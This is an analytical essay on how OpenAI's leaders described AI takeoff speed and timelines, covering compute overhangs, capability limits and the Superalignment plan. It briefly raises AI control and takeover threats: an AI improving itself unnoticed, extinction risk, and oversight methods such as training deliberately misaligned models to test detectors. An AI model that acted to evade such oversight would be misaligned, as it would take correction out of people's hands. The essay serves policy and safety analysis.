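# How OpenAI's leaders have described AI takeoff, from "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023) to "The Gentle Singularity" (2025)

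## Takeoff, timelines and how to compare statements about them

An AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Estimates of how long that would take range from minutes to centuries. Public forecasts by the leaders of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, matter more than most because the company builds some of the most capable AI systems, and its leaders' expectations influence what it builds next and how fast.

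Most of the statements come from four people. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was interested in takeoff before OpenAI was founded. In his 2015 blog posts *Machine Intelligence*, he warned that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", or might stay gradual. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist until he left in 2024, when Jakub Pachocki took over.

Statements by OpenAI's leaders do not all have the same standing. The Charter that OpenAI published in 2018 is company policy, and *Planning for AGI and beyond* appeared on the company's site, in its name, in February 2023. *The Gentle Singularity*, in which Altman announced in June 2025 that the takeoff had started, appeared on his personal blog, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, and is not binding. Still, it would be odd to treat a chief executive's view of where his company is heading as a purely private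 opinion, and Altman himself moves between speaking as an individual and speaking for OpenAI. In that essay, "we" means the whole industry at one point and OpenAI alone a paragraph later.

### Two stretches of time

The timeline is the time from now until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that is generally as capable as people or more so. The takeoff is the stretch from there to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A forecaster can combine any timeline with any takeoff. The figures here are only examples:

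| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | AGI in 5 years, superintelligence 15 years later | AGI in 5 years, superintelligence 6 months later |
| **Long timeline** | AGI in 40 years, superintelligence 15 years later | AGI in 40 years, superintelligence 6 months later |

OpenAI used the same grid in February 2023. It reported that many at the company thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest combination, partly because it would leave less of a "compute overhang" (existing computing power not yet used for AI).

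A year before AGI differs in value from a year after it, because safety researchers and legislators have to guess what the systems will be like until they exist. Once they can examine the systems, they may have very little time.

Where the timeline stops and the takeoff starts depends on what counts as AGI, and OpenAI has used several definitions that could be met in different years, or even different decades. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that answers every question well but needs a person to tell it what to do next would not be autonomous enough. One that can do all office work but cannot nurse a patient or wire a house may not meet the "most" requirement, depending on how physical labour is counted. In February 2023 the company wrote instead of AI systems "generally smarter than humans", without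 mentioning autonomy or work. TIME reported in January 2025 that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, used a financial definition, under which AGI would arrive when a system could generate the maximum profits that the earliest investors can claim, then about $100 billion.

The end point of a takeoff, superintelligence, is also loosely defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word popular, applies it to a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. His definition doesn't specify how large the gap must be.

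This vagueness can make forecasters seem to disagree when they expect the same events. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra observed on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean something milder by the word, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer. Suppose two forecasters expect the same sequence: AI does most office work in 2028, matches the best human experts at all mental work in 2031 and becomes superintelligent in 2033. One calls the 2028 system AGI and so predicts a five-year takeoff, while the other reserves the term for the 2031 system and predicts a two-year takeoff. Their timelines and takeoff lengths differ only because they define AGI differently.

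### What "slow" measures

Bostrom measured takeoff in calendar time. AI Impacts summarised his scale in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), with a slow takeoff taking decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Usage has changed considerably since then. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* remarked that “slow takeoff” means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another.

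Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed in 2018 to look at the world economy instead. Under his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to what the world is used to, doubling takes more than 23 years. The test is therefore whether the world has several years of extraordinary growth before growth becomes explosive, or goes almost directly from ordinary to explosive growth.

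AI Impacts, a research group, looked for periods in history that failed the general form of this test, in which output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times that number. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. Estimates of output that far back are sparse, so the dates are uncertain. The Industrial Revolution was therefore a slow takeoff by this standard, which shows that a "slow" takeoff can still bring great upheaval.

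Many writers also use "slow" to mean continuous, or without sudden jumps. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If a new system gains overnight what would have taken ten years at that rate, that is a ten-year discontinuity. The LessWrong essay objects to calling a continuous takeoff "slow" and suggests that it might well take less calendar time than a discontinuous one, since AI would be speeding up AI development all along and not only at the end.

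A small calculation, adapted from *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, shows how fast a smooth takeoff can be. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and their output grows by 3% annually. AI produces 1 unit in the first year, and its output triples every year. Suppose also that AI can substitute for people completely, so that total output is the sum of the two.

| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth over the year |
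|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 3 | 106 | 5% |
| 2 | 106 | 9 | 115 | 9% |
| 3 | 109 | 27 | 136 | 18% |
| 4 | 113 | 81 | 194 | 42% |
| 5 | 116 | 243 | 359 | 85% |
| 6 | 119 | 729 | 848 | 136% |

Output more than triples between year 1 and year 5, before it first doubles within a single year of the table, so this takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. AI stays on its trend throughout, yet the economy goes from growing at 5% a year to more than doubling annually five years later.

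If AI grows tenfold each year instead of threefold, the curve is just as smooth, but the total runs 101, 113, 206, 1,109. The first one-year doubling then comes without a four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff counts as fast. Knowing that progress will be continuous therefore gives us very little idea of how long people will have to react.

Serious forecasts also describe takeoff as continuous but fast. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The blog compared such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at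 every point but still dangerous to ski down.

Davidson measures takeoff by what AI could do, while Christiano measures it by what the economy does, and the two measures could give very different results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in fast takeoff, rejected the growth test for this reason. Christiano had described the fast scenario as one in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he expects growth to stay at about 5% until AI kills everyone within seconds, so the takeoff would never show up in economic statistics. Readers who find that forecast far too grim can still accept his point about measurement. Cotra prefers to look at physical technology, and asks how many years' worth of progress at the old human pace would happen in each calendar year in fields such as batteries and robotics.

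### Recursive self-improvement

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those do the next round of research faster. The speed-up depends on what this loop has to include. On the fast view, as Cotra describes it, AI that has fully automated AI research improves its own software so quickly that it leaves people far behind within months. On the slow view, the loop also includes physical production. Better AI needs more chips and factories to make them, so the loop is complete only once AI has taken over that production, and takeoff takes years. Both views include this feedback, and even on the slow view the world becomes unrecognisable within years.

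The phrase "recursive self-improvement" also covers weaker and stronger claims. In June 2025 Altman granted that people using AI tools to build better AI is not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided, and called the former "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In September 2026 OpenAI used the phrase in a similarly modest sense, to mean that AI helps develop more capable AI, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. People still set the research priorities, according to Fortune (2026), and more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's AI agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That same month, Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) introduced the subject as models teaching themselves autonomously. A claim that self-improvement has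 begun may therefore be almost trivially true in OpenAI's sense but false in Fortune's.

### Five questions

It is hard to compare a charter with a blog post written seven years later, for a different audience and in a different mood. It becomes easier if one puts the same five questions to each:

1. When will AGI arrive, and what does the speaker count as AGI?
2. How fast will AI go on from there, and by what measure?
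3. What mechanism will drive it: more computing power, better algorithms, AI doing the research?
4. What should developers do about the pace?
5. How large is the risk?

A statement differs in substance from an earlier one if it gives a different answer to any of these questions, and only in tone if it gives the same answers in warmer or grimmer words.

The Charter offers a good example of an answer to the fourth question. OpenAI committed itself to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Withdrawing that promise would be a substantive change, however friendly the wording. A change in emphasis is harder to judge. Altman published new principles for the company in April 2026, and heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its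 mission* (2026), found less in them about AGI and more about power. That could reflect a new forecast, a new policy or only a new audience, and finding out which requires looking at the particular commitments.

Omissions also make statements hard to compare. If an essay does not mention extinction, it does not follow that the writer now considers it less likely. A later predicted date for AGI may not mean that the speaker expects slower progress if the speaker has also adopted a stricter definition of AGI.

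### Preferences, forecasts and descriptions

Statements about takeoff can also sound alike when some express preferences and others make predictions. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe", which is a reason to prefer a slow takeoff, not a prediction of one. The prediction comes one sentence earlier, where OpenAI says it expects the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it starts slowly. The preference and the prediction are consistent, but a reader who remembers only the preference will think OpenAI predicted a slow takeoff, and will then mistake any later prediction of a fast one for a reversal.

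In 2025 Altman said that living through the singularity (an older name for runaway technological change) will probably feel "impressive but manageable". This describes experience rather than speed. His reason was that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", which would be true of a three-year takeoff as well as a thirty-year one. Someone living in year 5 of the table above, with output up 85% in twelve months, might also call life manageable, having got used to 42% growth the year before.

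## February 2023: short timelines and a slow takeoff as the safest path

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023, about three months after it released ChatGPT. Altman wrote the post and showed drafts to people with very different views of takeoff. They included Paul Christiano, who had devised the growth test for slow takeoff, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long warned of sudden takeoffs.

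Altman gave three reasons why "many of us" at OpenAI considered a short timeline with a slow takeoff "the safest quadrant" of the grid. Developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon. A short timeline was also more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, because the compute overhang would be smaller. And a slow takeoff would leave more time to work out by experiment how to make AI safe, and for society to adapt.

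On OpenAI's page, all this is in a footnote to a sentence in which Altman rejects the idea of stopping AGI development forever. The note begins with the "gifts" that the field had received, such as the likelihood that AGI would need huge amounts of computing power, so that the world would know who was building it. The passage about quadrants comes next. A copy on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, has the passage both in the running text and in the notes (*Sam Altman: Planning for AGI and beyond*), which makes it easy to mistake for one of the post's main claims. In the main text of the original, Altman wrote only that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one, and he gave the reason for hurrying in the footnote.

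### Did Altman also expect a slow takeoff?

Altman did not predict in the footnote which of the four combinations would occur; the post's forecast of quick final stages is in the main text. He also thought it likely that progress would continue after the first AGI, possibly at the rate of the past decade for a long time. He gave no timeline in years for any of this.

Altman had gone further in an interview with the journalist Connie Loizos a month before the post. He told her that short timelines with a slow takeoff was "the world I think we're heading to", as well as the safest one and the one he most hoped for, according to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. He expected the arrival of AGI to be blurry and more gradual than people thought, with "hugely different opinions" about when it had happened.

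In March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Altman asked Fridman about the grid, with takeoff starting either next year or in 20 years and lasting either one year or ten (or five, he then said). Both men thought an early start was safer. Altman called a slow takeoff with short timelines "the most likely good world" and said OpenAI was trying to have the greatest possible impact in that world. This is a weaker, more careful claim than the one he made in January, because it means only that this is the most likely of the good outcomes, and a fast takeoff could still be more likely overall. He said he was "very afraid" of fast takeoffs, but that same spring he told the New York Times that it would be a "very slow takeoff".

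If OpenAI's leaders later predicted a fast takeoff, that would reverse the position in the interviews, but it might not reverse the one in the post. The two positions can be reconciled, for example by a ten-year takeoff in which most of the change comes in the last two years, but Altman did not spell out any such scenario.

Not everyone at OpenAI shared the view attributed to "many of us." Asked online about the newspaper interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that a lot of people at the company were mistaken. He expected a much faster takeoff and put the chance of disaster at about 80%.

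### The compute overhang

The overhang argument starts from the fact that chips get cheaper every year, whether or not anyone is close to AGI. If developers are already using all the computing power they can afford when they reach AGI, the takeoff can go no faster than manufacturers can make more chips and developers can pay for them. If AI research has fallen behind the hardware, however, developers can immediately expand the first AGI using existing cheap computing power.

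To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years. One AGI system needs 100 units of computing power to run, and the leading developer can afford 1,000 units today. Researchers could invent AGI today, or they could stop working on AI for ten years while chips keep improving and then immediately invent the same AGI.

| | AGI today | AGI after a ten-year stop |
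|---|---|---|
| Units the developer can afford on the day | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Units needed for one AGI system | 100 | 100 |
| Systems running on the first day | 10 | 320 |
| Further years of chip progress needed to reach 320 | 10 | 0 |

The developer reaches 320 systems with or without the stop. Without it, the growth takes ten years and safety researchers can study ten systems, then twenty, then forty, whereas with it the same growth happens in a day.

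But the result depends on what researchers do during the ten years. If they work on AI throughout, they use each year's new chips as they arrive, and little hardware is idle when they succeed. Unused hardware accumulates if they stop, or if AGI depends on a single idea that nobody has until year ten. The argument is therefore much stronger against a pause followed by a rush than against AGI that simply takes a long time to build. Altman's phrase "shorter timelines" does not distinguish between the two.

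Readers on the forum LessWrong raised a more awkward problem. A very short timeline could itself create an overhang, because AGI would arrive while developers were still spending only a fraction of what they could. If a developer built AGI with $100 million worth of computing power, and investors offered $10 billion once they saw it working, the developer could expand its computing power a hundredfold without waiting for any technical progress, provided it could outbid other users for existing chips. That expansion is about three times the overhang in the table.

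Past growth in computing power suggests that budgets matter more than chip prices here. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the computing power used to train AI models had grown roughly a hundred-millionfold since 2010. Doubling every two years for fourteen years gives a factor of only 128. Most of the rest must have come from developers spending more and from chips better suited to AI.

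Whether an early AGI means a small overhang therefore depends on how close developers are to the limits of money and manufacturing when they build it. Lovely thinks the first human-level system will probably need computing power near those limits. If so, Altman's reasoning holds, but it is hard to see how AGI could also have been very close in early 2023, when budgets still had much room to grow.

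Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also reconstructed a version of the argument that concerns software in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He imagines an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably still study and control, and a later one with an IQ of 1,000, which they perhaps could not. If researchers have already found the easy ways to get more out of a given computer, the only way to get from 200 to 1,000 is to buy much bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If they haven't, the weaker system might find those improvements itself and make the jump before anyone notices. The point about cheap chips piling up doesn't undermine this version, which doesn't depend on a stockpile, but it does require the easy improvements to run out.

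### Safest, or only likelier to be slow?

Even if overhangs work as Altman thought, it seems odd to call a short timeline with a slow takeoff the *safest* quadrant. A long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would give people just as much time with advanced systems, and extra decades to prepare. Outsiders who made the most favourable case they could for OpenAI's position on LessWrong conceded this. They understood the argument to be that a long timeline with a slow takeoff may be best on paper, but waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely.

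Suppose, again with invented figures, that with a short timeline things go well 90% of the time if takeoff is slow and 50% of the time if it is fast. A long timeline adds five percentage points to both. Suppose also that short timelines lead to a slow takeoff in 70% of cases and long ones in only 40%. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 78% with a short timeline and 71% with a long one, even though the long timeline is safer at either speed. If the chances of a slow takeoff are 60% and 50% instead, the long timeline is better overall, at 75% against 74%. On these assumptions, hurrying makes sense only if it raises the chance of a slow takeoff by more than 12.5 percentage points. The disagreement depends on the size of that increase, which Altman did not estimate.

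Short timelines are supposed to make coordination easier. In 2023 a handful of companies led the field, all of them Western, and most at least acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Over time more companies might join them, some founded by departing employees and some in China, which would make a joint decision to slow down harder to reach.

Lovely called this claim "far from obvious". Alexander thought recent history was evidence against it. Within months of OpenAI's advances in language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and unknown start-ups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. In his view, these advances had moved everyone forward together without giving any company a commanding lead. If he is right, a company that hurries towards AGI while it has few rivals may create more of them by doing so.

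Altman had mixed views about rivals. In the January interview he called competition good "at least until we get to AGI", and he hoped for several AGIs in the world so that nobody would become too powerful. That hope is reasonable, but each additional developer is one more party that would have to agree to slow down.

### The case for releasing models step by step

The remaining reason is that a slow takeoff gives more time to solve safety by experiment, and how much that time helps depends on how good the experiments are. Iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing successively stronger models, is meant to provide those experiments.

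In the post, Altman argues for gradual release mostly on the grounds that AI is hard to predict. OpenAI said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning in a vacuum very difficult, and that it was better to release weaker systems and learn from what happened. It said that it had itself failed to foresee how much the scale of models would matter, and that it had given up its early belief that it should release everything. Gradual release would also give the public and legislators time to decide what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". The aim was to minimise situations in which people have one shot to get it right. This is slightly weaker than the wording in Altman's draft, which spoke of avoiding such a situation, as Soares recorded in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

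OpenAI also planned to use AI to help people check the output of more complex models, and later to propose new ideas for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Each generation would help make the next one safe. That requires small steps between generations, because a system cannot do much to help check one that is far more capable.

ChatGPT is puzzling evidence on whether releasing models early prepares society for them. Altman told Loizos that outside developers had been able to use the model behind it for about ten months before OpenAI turned it into a chatbot, and that he had not understood why the public was so surprised. The early release had evidently prepared very few people. This could mean that releasing models does little to prepare society, or that it helps only when the product is easy enough for everyone to try. Altman leaned towards the second view,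 and the enormous attention ChatGPT attracted gives it some support.

Alexander objects that the argument for gradual release doesn't support OpenAI's pace. Somebody who wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and then release another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. Its approach was gradual only in that OpenAI wasn't working in secret and releasing everything at the end.

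He then gave the argument he guessed OpenAI had in mind. If the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones, they can use up that lead at any time by slowing down. Safety researchers should learn more from two extra years with systems that resemble dangerous ones than from two extra years with today's chatbots, so the careful developers should go at full speed until just before AI becomes dangerous. He added that an early scare, such as an AI killing a few people, would do more good five years before superintelligence than five months before.

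All of these are arguments for giving up time before AGI to gain time during the takeoff. Suppose a policy brings AGI forward by *a* years and lengthens the takeoff by *b* years, and one year of takeoff is worth *v* earlier years to safety researchers. The trade is worthwhile only if *b* × *v* is greater than *a*. Alexander gives a sense of what *a* might be by noting that forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and OpenAI was not responsible for all of the shift. But if researchers did lose twelve years and gain one year of takeoff, that year would have to be worth more than twelve earlier ones, and more still if there was a fair chance that developers would waste it by competing over products instead of slowing down.

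Comments from safety researchers give some reason to doubt that *v* is that high. Some told Alexander that existing models already kept them fully occupied. One of them thought that speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. Soares likewise believed that researchers could do many years' worth of useful work if progress in capabilities stopped at once. These researchers had a stake in the question, and they had not yet seen what more capable models could teach them. Still, it is a problem for OpenAI's argument if the people it meant to give more time would have preferred to have that time sooner.

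Soares had a deeper doubt about iterative deployment. He expected sharp changes in what AI could do and did not think that releasing weak systems beforehand would smooth them out. He told Altman that the policy looked to him like "a rationalization" for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. Altman left the sentences about takeoff unchanged. The two men largely agreed on speed, since Soares endorsed the forecast that the final stages would go quickly. They disagreed about whether lessons from the slow part would still apply in the fast part, which experience with chatbots could not settle in 2023.

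### What the post promised about slowing down

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it would operate as if the risks of AGI were existential, meaning that they could end humanity or ruin its future. In January Altman had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", although in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse than about an AI with bad intentions. In the post, he called for developers to slow down together "at critical junctures", which he thought might be necessary to give society time to adapt even if technical safety did not require it. He also suggested independent audits before new systems are released, public standards for when to stop a training run, and a way for major governments to know about the largest runs. He wrote that it might at some point be important for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increase the computing power used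 for new models.

Most of this is conditional, and the post names no event that would set it off. OpenAI promised that it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. In the draft the sentence had ended at "plans", and Soares had complained that it was vague. The added words made it clearer, but also narrower, because they cover what OpenAI releases and not what it builds. The policy in February 2023 was thus to go fast now and slow down later, at a moment that OpenAI would presumably recognise when it came. (In May its leaders would suggest an actual limit, on the yearly growth of AI capability.)

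Limiting the growth of training compute is also hard to reconcile with the footnote. Suppose the chip supply would let developers increase the compute in their training runs fourfold each year, and they agree to only double it. After five years they would be using 1/32 of the compute they could, the same overhang as after the ten-year stop in the table above. A single developer that broke the agreement could then make a very large jump. By Altman's reasoning, such a limit is safe only if something also restricts the chip supply, or if developers can raise the limit gradually and nobody cheats.

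Alexander compared the post to an imagined ExxonMobil statement on climate change, in which the company says all the right things and promises to do whatever environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be grateful but still wonder why the company keeps pumping oil in the meantime, and who decides when the threat has become real. Alexander acknowledged that the comparison is inexact. Every bit of warming does harm, while a chatbot may do almost none, so an AI company has a better excuse for delaying caution. He answered that even harmless chatbots use up the time left for safety research.

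He likewise asked who would judge whether a rival project was close enough to AGI, or safety-minded enough, for OpenAI to assist it as the Charter promised. Without an answer fixed in advance, OpenAI could always decide that the conditions had not yet been met. He still welcomed the post because it gave outsiders something to hold the company to, and he left a reminder in his text to check on 1 March 2024 whether anything had come of it.

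### Seven trillion dollars' worth of chips

A few weeks before that date, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about expanding chip production. The expansion would cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one upmanship* (2024), and OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would build the factories together. Daniel (2024) calculated in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* that the upper figure was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023.

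The figures came from unnamed sources, and Lovely predicted that Altman would never raise that much. But he pointed out that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. The plan also seemed to contradict the footnote, because if scarce computing power keeps a takeoff slow, making it plentiful speeds the takeoff up. The first reports of Altman's plans predated the headlines, appearing after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him in November 2023, nine months after the post. Two of the board members who voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had read the post in draft.

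The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose response is quoted in the discussion of Lovely's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the chip plan destroyed the justification for OpenAI's strategy. He wrote that nobody could ask for a huge increase in hardware and also insist on building AGI quickly to avoid a hardware overhang, or at least nobody could do so and be believed. Alexander was milder, and now thought that OpenAI cared about safety, but only as far as it could while scaling up AI as fast as possible.

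Altman's public answer did not address overhangs. He wrote on X that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substack posts about why it was going to fail.

A better defence is that an overhang consists of *unused* computing power, and AI companies would put these chips to work as soon as they left the factory. Growth would then be steep but steady, and developers could learn as they went, rather than facing the sudden release of ten years' worth of idle hardware. This is a fair point about the period before AGI, but it is weaker for the period afterwards, because a bigger chip industry can also expand a successful system faster. New factories also take years to build, so if AGI was as close as Altman believed, much of their output might have arrived just as the takeoff began.

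Commenters under Lovely's essay suggested other motives. Altman might think that getting the benefits of AI to people alive today is worth some extra risk. Or he might want special chips that would keep OpenAI ahead at decisive moments, although another commenter objected that the plan sounded more like an attempt to increase the supply for everyone. Neither motive is discreditable, but neither has much to do with overhangs. The overhang argument implies that one should build AI soon and should not rush to build more chips. Altman had acted on the first implication, which suited a company that wanted to build AI anyway, and was now working against the second.

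This suggests that the argument had little influence when it conflicted with something OpenAI wanted, which limits how well the footnote can explain the company's later choices. Altman may still have been sincere in February 2023 and changed his mind later, and Lovely invited him to say so. In October 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, costing about $1.4 trillion over the years. The same month, OpenAI added a notice to *Planning for AGI and beyond* warning that the post contained outdated information about the company's structure, but the notice did not mention the compute overhang.

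## May to July 2023: superintelligence within a decade

Altman's February post gave no dates and was mainly about AGI. On 22 May 2023 he, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a shorter text about what comes after AGI. They thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed experts in most fields and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations of the time. That month Brockman told a San Francisco conference that it was time to think seriously about superintelligence as well as general intelligence, according to Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023). OpenAI's leaders were discussing superintelligence in public two years before *The Gentle Singularity*.

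This forecast is cautious, since "conceivable" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance. The systems described are also not obviously superintelligent, because AI that exceeds experts in most fields is close to the Charter's definition of AGI. The comparison with a corporation is ambiguous too. The largest companies at the time had annual sales of about $600 billion, and the world economy was about $100 trillion a year. If all AI systems together did the work of one such company, they would account for at most 0.6% of world output and would barely count toward Christiano's growth test. If each system could do that much, developers could run many of them, which would transform the economy.

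The three men wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed existing efforts, or developers could agree to limit how much the capability of the most advanced AI grows each year. The agreement would be backed by a new international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would oversee every project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could start following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. Companies and open-source developers below the threshold would need no licences or audits.

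### How a yearly limit would slow a takeoff

The original describes the limit in half a sentence and gives no number or unit. To see its effect, suppose regulators have a reliable scale of AI capability, with AGI at 100 points and superintelligence at 170. AI gains 10 points a year while people do the research. After AGI, AI does more and more of the research itself, so it gains 10 points in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. The takeoff lasts three years, or seven with a limit of 10 points a year.

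In this example the limit does not delay AGI, because progress before AGI never exceeds 10 points a year. It slows progress only once AI speeds up AI research. A limit close to the existing pace would therefore produce the combination that Altman had called safest in February, a short timeline with a slow takeoff. A limit of 5 points would also double the time remaining until AGI. In February he had relied on scarce computing power to keep the takeoff slow, whereas this proposal relied on an agreement. The three men were proposing a slow takeoff rather than predicting one, and if anything the proposal suggests that they feared a fast takeoff, since a slow one would not need a limit.

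A limit on capability would also cover gains from better algorithms, a large source of progress that the limit on training compute OpenAI suggested in February would miss. If developers may only double their training compute each year, but better algorithms make each unit four times as useful, their effective computing power still grows eightfold. One would also expect AI to produce better algorithms once it does AI research.

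Capability is much harder to police, however. An inspector can count chips before a training run starts, but nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it exists. If a new model turns out to be 25 points better than the last one, the developer has already broken the limit, and someone must decide whether to delete the model, lock it away or allow its use inside the company. Internal use would defeat the purpose, because the model could speed up work on its successor. There is no obvious scale either. A model can improve enormously at programming and hardly at all at biology, and developers can train for whatever test the regulators choose. (In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how smart superintelligence may get, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported.)

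The limit would also apply only at the frontier, so developers who were behind could go faster until they caught up. After a few years, many more companies might be at the frontier, and any of them could break the limit.

### The argument against stopping

An authority that could limit AI progress to 10 points a year could presumably also stop it, but OpenAI rejected that option as "unintuitively risky and difficult". The three men argued that people will want to build superintelligence because its benefits are so large, that building it costs less every year, that the number of developers is growing fast, and that the technology is already heading that way. They said stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

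Most of these reasons also count against their own proposal. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, a threshold that catches every dangerous project today would have to fall to 1/32 of its level in five years to catch equally capable projects. The lower threshold would also cover many of the smaller developers the three men wanted to leave alone. An authority that tracks computing power and energy use around the world would also amount to much of a surveillance regime.

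The best defence of a limit is that developers can still make progress under it, so they have less reason to cheat than under a ban. This helps while the limit hardly affects anyone, but the temptation to cheat grows once AI does the research. In the example above, a developer who cheated in the third year of the takeoff would gain 40 points instead of 10.

The argument is also against stopping permanently, and is weaker against a temporary pause. In March 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and many others had called for a six-month moratorium on the next generation of systems, which amounts to a limit of zero for half a year. Altman complained that their letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023).

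Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which appeared on 30 May, two weeks after he testified to the US Senate. Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, signed too. The one-sentence statement calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or remedy, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%. The signatures show that OpenAI's leaders took extinction seriously enough to say so publicly, but not how fast they expected takeoff to be.

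### Planning for superintelligence instead of AGI

On 5 July OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, would lead the team and wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They said superintelligence "seems far off now" but "could arrive this decade", and that it could lead to human extinction.

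The end of the decade comes about three years before the end of the ten-year period in the May text, but this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's forecast had changed in six weeks. Both statements are about what is possible, and anything that could happen by 2030 could also happen by 2033.

Leike and Sutskever wrote about superintelligence instead of AGI to stress a much higher level of ability. They sensibly chose the harder target because they had "a lot of uncertainty over the speed of development" in the next few years. If takeoff lasts ten years, researchers with a method for controlling AGI will have time to find a better one, but if it lasts six months, the method may be obsolete before they finish testing it. A method that works on superintelligence is useful in both cases. Altman's February plan, to learn from each model in time for the next, depended much more on takeoff being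 slow.

Existing methods would not be enough. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people rate highly. This fails when people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Leike and Sutskever therefore wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use huge amounts of computing power to have it solve the rest of the alignment problem. AI systems would help people judge work that they could not judge alone. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

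This plan still needs the takeoff to last for some time. AI that can do alignment research as well as a person can probably do other AI research too, so it would become available at about the time the takeoff begins. Running many copies could partly make up for this. Ten thousand copies working at human speed would do 5,000 years' worth of research in six months, if they could divide up the work and people could trust the results. They would help much less with experiments that have to run one after another.

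The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027. Leike and Sutskever called this "incredibly ambitious" and did not promise success. They also required that any solution come with evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers.
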